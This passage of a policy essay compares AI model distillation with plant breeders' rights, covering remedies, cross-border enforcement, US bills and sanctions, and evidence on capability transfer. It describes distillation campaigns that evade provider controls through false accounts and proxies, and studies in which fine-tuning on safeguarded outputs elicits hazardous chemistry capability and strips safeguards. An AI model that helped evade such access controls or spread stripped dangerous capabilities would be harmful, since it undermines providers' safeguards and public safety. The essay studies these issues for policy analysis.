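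The evidence is weakest on whether the answers improved the developer's model. The advisory lists skills that DeepSeek allegedly distilled, such as legal work and creative writing, but does not estimate how good its models would have been at them without distillation. EconoTimes points out that Anthropic's figures do not measure how much the Chinese AI industry depends on distillation either. A provider could roughly estimate the contribution from its logs, but a proper estimate would need the developer's data and saved versions of its model. The developer has little reason to hand these over unless a tribunal can hold a refusal against it.

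How much this matters depends on the legal claim. A provider suing over fake accounts may not need to show that any model improved, so it could rely mostly on the kind of evidence it already has. Under a right modelled on essential derivation, the same evidence would be enough only to request the training records.

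## Choosing remedies and enforcing across borders

A breeder who proves that a variety was derived from hers can usually choose to stop its sale or take a share of the income. AI providers have mostly relied on banning accounts and asking the US government to act. The government can punish a foreign laboratory in ways a provider cannot, but the provider receives no money from those measures.

### What a breeder can obtain

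UPOV's convention requires "appropriate legal remedies" and leaves each member to choose them. In the European Union, anyone who sells a protected variety without permission can face an injunction and owes the holder reasonable compensation, even if the infringement was innocent. Someone who acted intentionally or negligently also owes damages for any further loss. Courts can order the infringer to recall or destroy the stock. In Britain the holder can claim the infringer's profits instead of damages. American courts must award at least a reasonable royalty and may triple the damages.

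Compensation usually equals the fee that an honest licensee would have paid. In Geistbeck (2012), two German farmers had replanted more saved seed than they declared. The EU's Court of Justice held that they owed the full licence fee for the undeclared seed, not the reduced fee for farm-saved seed.

That measure would be hard to apply to a distilled model, because providers do not normally license competitors to train on their answers, so there is no going rate. The ordinary usage price is far too low to serve as one. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the 4.3 billion tokens of reasoning and other examples that DeepSeek used for its R1 student models would cost about $65,000, and a distiller with a paid account has already paid that. A court would have to estimate what a willing laboratory would have charged for the ability itself.

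Destruction has a closer counterpart in orders to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. The commission was protecting consumers, not a competitor, but a court could make a similar order against a distiller. The order would work only if the distiller still held every copy of the model.

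### Payment or denial

Breeders normally license an essentially derived variety instead of blocking it, because once the second breeder has registered it, neither breeder can sell it without the other's permission. If growers want the new variety, both breeders lose money until they agree on a royalty. EU law also allows a compulsory licence for a derived variety when the public interest requires it, and the first breeder then receives a royalty.

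A model provider would have less reason to agree. A derived plant often has something the original lacks, such as a new colour, but a student model is more often a cheaper substitute for its teacher. The provider could refuse and keep its customers.

Payment would suit a dispute between two companies that sell to the same customers, where the main harm is lost revenue. It makes little sense when the concern is who has the ability. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and a royalty from a Chinese laboratory would not address the American government's concern about military use. Just Security also warns that students may lose their teacher's safeguards while keeping much of its ability, and a fee would not make a student that helps people build weapons any safer.

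The provider's interest and the public's can therefore differ. A provider might accept a good royalty for a dangerous student model, or demand a ban on a harmless one. If a government wants to stop a dangerous ability from spreading, it should probably regulate the ability directly rather than depend on a company's decision to sue.

### Following a crop across a border

A plant breeder's right applies only in the territory that granted it. Nador Cott Protection (NCP), the owner of the Nadorcott mandarin, has separate rights in the European Union and South Africa. Its British right began as part of the EU right and became independent on 1 January 2021, after Britain left the EU. Anyone may plant the tree in a country where NCP has no right.

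Breeders can partly get around this by asserting their right over the harvest when it enters a country where they have one. This claim is a fallback, available only if someone used the propagating material without permission and the breeder had no "reasonable opportunity" to act against that use first.

The EU's Court of Justice applied these conditions to Nadorcott in 2019. A Spanish grower had bought trees from a nursery before the EU right took full effect. The court held that planting trees and picking fruit does not count as multiplying the variety. The holder could claim on the fruit only if it came from an unauthorised use of the trees or cuttings. The nursery had not needed permission to multiply them at that time.

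The High Court case *Nador Cott Protection SAS v Asda Stores Limited & Anor* (2026) concerned fruit grown abroad and sold in British supermarkets. Asda argued that even if the Tang Gold variety was essentially derived, Nador Cott Protection (NCP) had lost its claim because it had had a reasonable opportunity to act against the growers. NCP replied that the British statute refers to British rights, which it could not exercise abroad, and that it had had no reasonable opportunity to act there in any case.

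Both readings have awkward results. If only British rights count, a breeder never has an opportunity to act against foreign trees, so it could ignore the orchards, wait for the fruit and sue the supermarket. If foreign rights count, the breeder may have to win in each country of origin before it can stop imports, and the supermarket can sell the fruit in the meantime.

According to UPOV's 2013 notes on harvested material, unauthorised use can occur only in a territory where the breeder has a right in force. On that view, fruit grown lawfully in a country without protection would not give rise to a claim anywhere. The opposite view would let a British right restrict what farmers lawfully do in another country. The outcome of the case did not depend on this issue.

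Suing at the source is slow. The University of California applied for an EU right in Tang Gold in June 2011 and received it in October 2014. NCP's actions in Spain and South Africa were still running when the British judgment came out in March 2026, almost 15 years after the university applied. Few models would still have commercial value after that long.

The holder can avoid the reasonable-opportunity condition if the goods count as propagating material. *Court case in the Netherlands* (Blok, 2021) describes a dispute about amaryllis bulbs. A grower's licence had ended, and another grower continued producing the bulbs and sold them to consumers. The District Court of The Hague decided that the bulbs were not propagating material, and that if they were harvested material, the breeder had already had a reasonable opportunity to act. The Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that a bulb can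 produce a whole plant and that it does not matter if the person growing it is a consumer. The Dutch Supreme Court dismissed a further appeal in 2021.

By this reasoning, a downloaded open-weight model would count as propagating material even if the user only wants to chat with it. A claim on answers from a model on a foreign server would still have to meet the extra conditions. A provider might fail the reasonable-opportunity condition if it had watched a distiller's accounts for weeks before banning them, though it would reply that it needed the time to find out who ran them.

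### Bodies that collect for breeders

A royalty on saved seed may be only a few euros for one field. Few breeders could afford to collect it alone, so many use a joint body. The British Society of Plant Breeders and Germany's Saatgut-Treuhandverwaltung (STV) collect these royalties, and in Spain the Club de Variedades Vegetales Protegidas brought the 2019 Nadorcott case. The Anti-Infringement Bureau in Brussels investigates illegal copying of vegetable varieties.

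The sums depend on national agreements. Where breeders and farmers have none, EU rules set the fee for saved seed at 50% of the licensed rate. France collects from the harvest instead. In 2001 it began charging farmers €0.50 for each tonne of soft wheat they delivered, with a refund for those who had bought certified seed. Breeders receive 85% of the proceeds and a research fund gets the other 15%. Collecting at the grain elevator is much easier than finding out what each farmer planted.

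The Court of Justice has limited these bodies' powers. In 2003 it held that a breeder cannot demand information from a farmer without some indication that the farmer has used the protected variety. In 2023 it struck down a rule that let STV claim at least four times the licence fee from repeat intentional offenders, because compensation should reflect the holder's loss.

Providers have no comparable collecting body. The Frontier Model Forum helps them exchange information about distillers, but it has no licences to administer. If providers sold licences, charging the cloud companies that host student models would resemble the French system, and those companies already meter usage. Someone would still have to decide how much is owed for each student model, and to which provider. French wheat farmers avoid that argument because they all pay the same rate.

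### China's derivation rule

China adopted a rule on essentially derived varieties when it revised its Seed Law in December 2021, although no treaty required it to. It belongs to UPOV under the 1978 version of the convention, which contains no such rule. The revised law took effect in March 2022 and requires the original breeder's consent for commercial use of a derived variety. It also allows damages of up to five times the ordinary amount for serious intentional infringement, and up to 5 million yuan when the loss is impossible to calculate.

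The derivation rule began to apply to the first ten farm crops only in July 2026, more than four years later, because officials first had to settle the tests and thresholds. A similar rule for models would need tests that do not yet exist for frontier systems, and a four-year delay would be long given how quickly AI changes.

China's example suggests that a country's position can change as its industry has more to protect. Chinese laboratories now have valuable models too, but most of their best-known ones are open-weight, and a developer that gives its model away has less reason to want a right to stop others from distilling it.

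### American measures against distillers

Account bans remain the main measure a provider can take by itself. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts. A ban stops further collection but does not affect a student model that the laboratory has already trained.

The White House set out its policy in NSTM-4, a memorandum that Michael Kratsios, the director of its science and technology office, sent to federal departments on 23 April 2026. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the memorandum commits the administration to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The memorandum imposes no penalties and accepts that distillation has legitimate uses. Asia Times quotes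 its concession that models from secret distillation campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The day after the memorandum was sent, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

**Sharing information** is hard because the providers are competitors, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other. According to Just Security, courts would probably allow narrow exchanges about fraudulent accounts and attack methods, but cautious company lawyers would limit them anyway. It recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue a statement like their 2014 one on cybersecurity, followed by protection in statute. A bill that four members of Congress introduced in July would allow more sharing (Office of Senator Adam Schiff,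 *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported a separate attempt in September.

**Trade restrictions** would go further. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and nobody may supply them with controlled American goods and technology without a licence. Officials can add an organisation if specific facts give them "reasonable cause to believe" that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests. They would not have to prove that a student was derived from any teacher.

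Just Security recommends starting with this list. If the laboratories continue, the government would bar American cloud companies from renting them computers for training, then sanction individual executives and proxy operators, and finally block all the laboratories' property under American jurisdiction. The steps are meant to leave room for a laboratory to stop and for the government to relent.

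Zhipu's case gives reason to doubt the first step. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic accused it of a distillation campaign in the summer of 2026. A listing restricts what a laboratory can buy, and a laboratory that reaches Claude through false accounts is already evading restrictions. Listed Chinese companies have also set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. A rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones would have helped, but the United States suspended it until November 2026 under a trade truce with China.

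Zhou found that, as of mid-October, the government had put no laboratory on the list for distillation. Hansen (2026) was still calling for such listings on 15 November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

### The bills in Congress

The most developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The distiller must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials may infer the purpose from the queries' volume, coordination, focus on particular abilities, and timing relative to another model's development.

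The offence is therefore taking the answers. Officials would not need to show that doing so improved the student model, the point on which the public evidence is weakest. A provider could also decide what counts as an attack by changing its terms. A foreign customer who signed up honestly and paid in full could commit an attack by training a small model on the answers.

As introduced, the bill covers distillers from any foreign country but not American ones, whereas a plant breeder's right applies to domestic and foreign infringers alike. Covering only foreign distillers makes sense for a national-security law, but it would not help a provider whose model is distilled by an American competitor.

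The Secretary of State would have 180 days to identify the attackers and would then publish their names. The President could freeze their property but would not have to. A committee would also vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, but the original text limits that vote to attackers identified after the first assessment and sets a 210-day deadline. If the assessment took its full 180 days, the vote would cover only one month of new findings and miss the laboratories that prompted the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has since amended the text. It approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 after a session on 22 April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*.

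The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports the bill with changes, including one that concerns distillation by the American government. Commercial models refuse up to 98% of some kinds of military query, which gives the armed forces a reason to train models without those restrictions. The center wants Congress to state that distilling a lawfully bought or licensed model is different from using false accounts.

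A Senate bill, the BLADE Act, has the same combination of public naming, export controls and financial sanctions (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). Another proposal would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). None of the bills in the table appears to have become law by December 2026.

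| Bill | What it would do | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Name attackers; consider export controls; allow asset freezes | House committee approved it, April |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Let companies share more information | Introduced, July |
| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | Similar to H.R. 8283 | Introduced, August |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Ban federal use of Chinese models and software built on them | Introduced, October |
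| NIST guidance bill | Produce federal guidance on distillation | Reported, October |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Ban Defense Department use of listed Chinese models and their derivatives | Senate committee approved the defence bill by October |

Section 1651 comes closest to a derivation rule. According to Zhou, it covers models whose parameters or training outputs are "substantially derived" from a restricted model, including through distillation. Unlike plant law, it gives the source's owner no rights over the derivative, which is forbidden because its source is Chinese.

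The word "substantially" would cause familiar problems. Many developers have trained models on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, and an American contractor may not know that it is using one of these models. The Defense Department would need either honest training records or a test that measures how much a model learned from R1. By October, the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), so the two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

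### Responses from China

China's government has rejected the accusations and, as Martindale reports, warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Just Security considers restrictions on exports of critical minerals the most serious threat, because the United States has little capacity to process some of them. American AI companies earn too little in China to be a good target for retaliation.

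Fudan University argues that Washington has turned a common technique into a security issue to protect American companies' profits. It cites DeepSeek's designs for handling long texts efficiently as innovations that no one could have copied from a teacher model's answers. This fairly answers the claim that Chinese models are merely copies, but a laboratory can invent a better architecture and still train it on answers it was forbidden to collect. Fudan also expects restrictions to push Chinese developers towards greater independence.

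The companies themselves have said much less, and DeepSeek's earlier denial about R1 does not address the campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026.

### Acting against a derived model at home

NCP could not easily stop foreign growers, so it sued a British supermarket and its importer. A provider could similarly act against American companies that host the Chinese laboratory's model, sell access to it or build products on it, rather than against the laboratory itself. American courts can reach these companies and their assets.

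A right modelled on the breeder's right would cover hosting fairly easily, because a cloud company that runs an open-weight student has to copy its parameters, which corresponds to multiplying seed. The teacher model's provider would not have to show that it had first tried to stop the laboratory that trained the student. If the student ran in China and sent only answers to American customers, the teacher model's provider would be in NCP's position.

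Existing law offers less. The US International Trade Commission can block imports made with stolen trade secrets, even when the theft took place abroad. In TianRui v. ITC (2011), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking railway wheels that a Chinese company had made with a stolen secret process. But in ClearCorrect v. ITC (2015), the same court held that the commission's power covers only physical articles, not electronic transmissions. The commission could perhaps stop a hard drive containing a student model's parameters at the border, but it could not stop a download of them.

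English copyright law has a different gap. In Getty Images v. Stability AI (2025), the High Court accepted that an intangible model can be an imported "article". Getty still lost this part of its claim, because a model that does not store copies of the pictures it learned from is not an infringing copy of them. Getty obtained permission to appeal. A student model contains few if any of its teacher's answers word for word, so a provider would face the same difficulty even if it owned the copyright in those answers.

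Such claims would often be made against companies that did nothing wrong. A cloud company cannot tell from a model's parameters where the training data came from. EU law allows a court to order payment instead of an injunction when the infringer acted neither intentionally nor negligently and an injunction would do disproportionate harm. This remedy would suit an innocent host, at least until it received good evidence of derivation.

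### Once the weights are public

In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). K3 is an open-weight model (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). If the accusation is right, anyone can now copy a file that contains whatever K3 learned from Fable.

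A court can do little to stop people from using a model once it is published. It cannot recall the copies, because each one fits on a few disks and gives no outward sign that it is running. If the model is only hosted, a court can order the developer to shut it down, and customers lose access that day.

Derivatives also multiply. Fudan counted more than 113,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen family by spring 2026. If an early Qwen model had been essentially derived from an American teacher, UPOV's rule for chains would give the teacher's owner a claim on every descendant that kept the relevant abilities. Most of the descendants' developers would not have known about the derivation, and few would be worth suing.

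Sanctions would create similar uncertainty. A freeze on Moonshot's property would clearly prohibit paying Moonshot, but it is much less clear whether an American company could keep using a copy of K3 that it had downloaded free under a permissive licence. Just Security recommends general licences and transition periods for such users.

After a student model's weights are published, a provider can collect payment more easily than it can block the model's use, because large commercial hosts are few, visible and already charge by the token. A provider that wants to block use has to act before release, when its evidence is weakest. It cannot yet test the student, so it has only its logs to show that someone collected its answers. The best tests work on open-weight models, which an examiner can download only once everyone else can too.

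## Judging whether enforcement slows diffusion and what it costs

Blocking a student model before its release is worth the trouble only if distillation gives the student abilities its developer could not soon have achieved by other means. Experiments show that distillation can transfer a lot of ability at little cost. It is much less clear how much of Chinese laboratories' progress is due to distillation.

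### How much ability a student gains

DeepSeek-R1 is still the best public case, because DeepSeek published scores for both the teacher and its students, each trained on about 800,000 examples. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, compares R1 with four students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The last row below, from DeepSeek's own paper, shows a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning instead of distillation. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

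| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

If the last row shows what the 32-billion-parameter student would have scored without R1, distillation closed 78% of the gap to the teacher on AIME, 47% on MATH and 43% on GPQA. A longer reinforcement-learning run would probably have lowered all three figures. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but scored little above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA.

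A more capable teacher does not always produce a better student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced weaker students than one with 32 billion. R1 in particular often improved a 3-billion-parameter student only slightly. Students also tended to learn less from a teacher in a distant model family, perhaps because its reasoning was unfamiliar.

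*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes students with fewer than a billion parameters that learned to summarise and classify articles. One teacher, a reasoning model, scored 88.6 for its summaries, and its student's score rose from about 56 to 75.1. Another teacher of the same size scored 68.8, and its student gained only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. But on short articles, the first teacher's students were less faithful to the source, scoring 55 against 74 for the second teacher's. That comparison used only 22 articles.

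Some gains also carry over less well to other tasks. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), four student models were trained on multi-step questions. Those trained on answers alone did better on the task they had practised, while those trained on full reasoning traces did better on a related task. If the same is true of frontier models, hiding the traces may hurt a distiller most on tasks for which it did not collect data.

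In *The Distillation Game*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned from the reasoning that GPT, Claude and Gemini models show to customers. Its score in school mathematics rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, but on the harder MATH problems it reached only 12% to 16%. Much of the first gain probably came from learning how to answer at all, since Meta reports scores of about 78% and 48% on these tests for its own instruction-tuned version of the same model.

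### Dangerous skills from harmless data

Anthropic makes a more worrying claim in its September threat report. In its own research, a student distilled from a frontier model could help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the student's better general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task. It also found significant gains in areas such as coding from fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories had collected. The report gives no scores or numbers of examples for either finding, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effects were.

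*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the closest published test. The researchers asked safeguarded frontier models harmless chemistry questions and fine-tuned open-weight models on the answers. This closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry capability between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model. The result supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's, because ordinary chemistry is closely related to hazardous chemistry. Anthropic researchers also took part, so the test is not fully independent.

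*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes student models that acquired a teacher model's preferences by training on lists of numbers generated by the teacher. This happened only when the teacher and student had started from the same or a very similar model, so it should not happen when a Qwen model is trained on Claude's outputs.

To test Anthropic's claim, an independent researcher would have to distil Claude on a large scale, which Anthropic's defences are meant to stop. Anthropic could solve this by letting a government institute run the experiment and publish the scores.

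### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been only four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

The measured gap between a model and the frontier depends heavily on who chooses the tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had picked, the gap looked more like two months. V4 scored 90% on GPQA against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on a programming test that CAISI had kept private. This pattern would fit Epoch AI's warning that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse in general, but a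 laboratory can also tune a model for public tests without distillation.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. K3 also ranked third in an independent index. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in October at around 3%, the lowest on record. Percentages can make a gap look small once most models score highly, as V4's six-point deficit on GPQA shows.

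Distillation is only one possible reason the followers stay this close. They have much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation reduces the compute a laboratory needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it, but it calls the evidence patchy. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an American open model that outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of the reason.

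American laboratories probably have an advantage in talent, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. Published research helps everyone, though it may help most where one laboratory gives away a strong model. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem repeats an explanation that DeepSeek releases a near-frontier base model and other Chinese laboratories close the rest of the gap with further training. In testimony to a House committee in April, Chan listed distillation with other responses to scarce chips, such as storing a model's parameters in fewer bits.

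AI researcher Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects, estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax took 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude in the campaigns disclosed in February, far more than the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Still, Lambert does not consider distillation a crucial factor. He calls its benefits "very jagged" and points out that large-scale reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts, which a teacher model cannot supply.

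Neither the American agencies nor Anthropic has measured how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. The review shows that the practice is common, but not how much worse the Chinese models would be without it.

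### The first signs of an effect

The crackdown of autumn 2026 is a crude test of whether enforcement slows diffusion. Zhipu missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

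An American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November. It came too late to explain much of the delay so far, but it could push the release from the end of the year into 2027. The model is also very large, at roughly 3 trillion parameters, and large models are often late. A delay of a month or two with one anonymous explanation is weak evidence, though it is more direct than anything published before.

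After OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's models (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If distilling those models works nearly as well, OpenAI and Anthropic have protected themselves without slowing Moonshot much. Ahmed (2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*) expects chip controls and the crackdown together to put Chinese models up to nine months behind, only two months more than the average since 2023.

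### What plant variety rights did for breeding

Economists have had decades to study plant variety rights and still disagree about whether the rights produced better plants. Alston and Venner (2002), in *The Effects of the US Plant Variety Protection Act on Wheat Genetic Improvement*, found that the 1970 act had raised neither private investment in wheat breeding nor wheat yields, though private varieties spread from 3% of American wheat land in 1970 to 30% in the 1990s. They concluded that the act had served mainly as a marketing tool.

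*But Are They Meritorious?* (Kolady and Lesser, 2009), a study of wheat in Washington State, was more favourable. It found that the act had attracted private breeders, who produced high-yielding varieties. Naseem, Oehmke and Schimmelpfennig (2005) also found a positive effect on cotton yields. The benefit may differ between crops and regions.

Counting registrations would overstate how much protection encourages breeding. In *Did Plant Patents Create the American Rose?* (2012), Moser and Rhode studied plant patents, an older American right for plants that growers propagate from cuttings. Roses accounted for nearly half of all plant patents granted between 1931 and 1970, but breeders patented fewer than 20% of new roses, and the number of new roses per year did not rise.

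Plant variety rights may also have helped large companies. *Concentration in Ownership of Plant Variety Rights* (Srinivasan, 2003) found that a few owners held a large share of the rights in many crops. It is hard to say how much the rights contributed to this concentration, because seed companies were also merging and buying biotechnology patents.

There is little direct evidence on whether the breeder's exemption helped follow-on breeding. *Flowers of Invention* (Moscona, 2021) studies the utility patents that became available for American crops in 1985, which have no such exemption. New varieties and yields both increased in the affected crops, so strong rights did not stop progress overall, though they may have stopped particular crosses. Moschini and Yerokhin (2008) used a mathematical model to show that an exemption is most likely to leave too little incentive when starting a research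 programme is very expensive. Starting a frontier AI programme is very expensive, so this result supports the providers' case, but only in theory.

Krieger and colleagues write that under the EDV rule breeders "seem to be more careful" in order to avoid disputes. They also think few cases reach court because breeders find the law complex and ambiguous. These are impressions rather than measurements, and Krieger works for a breeders' association. To help show whether the rule deters copying, a study could compare how many mutants of other people's varieties came onto the market before and after each country adopted it, but nobody appears to have published one.

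### Who bears the cost

Identity checks take an honest company little time, but they can shut out people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Technical defences such as Anthropic's protection for reasoning traces can also interfere with software that shortens a long conversation, inserts reminders or changes the available tools midway. Anthropic tells developers they may need to adjust such software.

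Restrictions that users cannot see are worse. When Anthropic introduced Fable 5's silent limits on some AI research in June, it expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and many researchers were angry too. Anthropic soon made the limits visible and apologised, in a statement that Willison reproduces. It had chosen invisible safeguards because people can probe visible ones, and because it could target invisible ones more narrowly and launch sooner. A provider that secretly degrades answers for suspected distillers faces the same choice and will anger some of the same people.

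Visible limits can also frustrate users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the model's cybersecurity and biology filters as quite sensitive. According to Anthropic's early figures, fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to a weaker model.

Strict rules would also hinder safety research. Researchers who develop tests for distillation, or study whether safeguards survive it, have to train student models on a teacher's answers. Most of them use open-weight teachers, and if the rules had no exception for research, closed models would be the ones outsiders understood least. Lambert recalls that academics and open-model developers worried a lot about providers' terms in 2022 and 2023, and relaxed only when no provider took action against the smaller developers. A statute would bring that worry back unless it included an exception for experiments, as plant law does.

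A strict rule would mainly benefit companies that already have the most compute. They can distil their own large models, while a start-up would have to pay for the whole search itself or find a teacher whose owner allows distillation. Many of those teachers are Chinese. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling. If K2.5 were essentially derived from Claude, a derivation rule might give Anthropic a claim against an American competitor that had broken no terms.

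### The case for bearing it

The security argument, that student models can lose their teacher's safeguards, is the strongest. Just Security also cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models, though the contracts do not show that abilities taken from American models improved those systems. But if distillation spreads a dangerous skill even a few months sooner, defenders have that much less time to prepare. This argument justifies strict controls on a few dangerous skills more easily than on writing or ordinary coding. General reasoning is harder to classify if Anthropic is right that it improves every other skill, including the dangerous ones.

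Just Security's other main argument is that laboratories need revenue to cover the billions they spend on training. Cheap student models reduce that revenue, but part of what the provider loses is money that customers save. CAISI found that V4 cost less to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Society loses later if providers respond by developing fewer or worse models, and nobody has published an estimate of that loss. The evidence from wheat is so mixed that it would be unwise to assume the effect is large.

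### Measuring whether a regime works

A government that helps to enforce restrictions should decide in advance how it will judge them. **Time to parity** is the obvious measure: the number of months between a frontier model's release and the first competing model that matches it on unpublished tests. Chip controls affect this too, so the government would need a comparison:

$$\Delta = (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}) - (K_{\text{after}} - K_{\text{before}})$$

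Here $L$ is the average lag in abilities that competitors could distil before the crackdown, and $K$ is the lag in abilities they could not distil, for instance because the provider had kept them in-house. Suppose $L$ rises from six months to nine and $K$ from eight to ten. Enforcement then accounts for one month of the three-month rise in $L$, and chips or something else for the other two. If better reasoning carries over to other skills, enforcement would also raise $K$, and the formula would understate the effect.

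**Cost per copied capability** would show whether distillation still pays. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million on accounts, data and training to gain 15 points on a benchmark, or about $67,000 a point. After a crackdown, it spends $3 million to gain 10 points, or $300,000 a point. If it could gain a point through its own reinforcement learning for $200,000, it would stop distilling, and enforcement would have tripled its cost per point. Outsiders cannot see these budgets, but they can track what proxy services charge for access to each model, which should rise if the defences are working.

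Both measures should cover all the major providers together, because otherwise a distiller that moves from Claude to Gemini will look like a success for enforcement. The evaluation should also count the drawbacks of enforcement, particularly the number of honest customers that providers block or ban for each campaign they stop. Providers will find many of those mistakes only if customers can appeal, so a government could reasonably require an appeals process with published results as a condition of its help.
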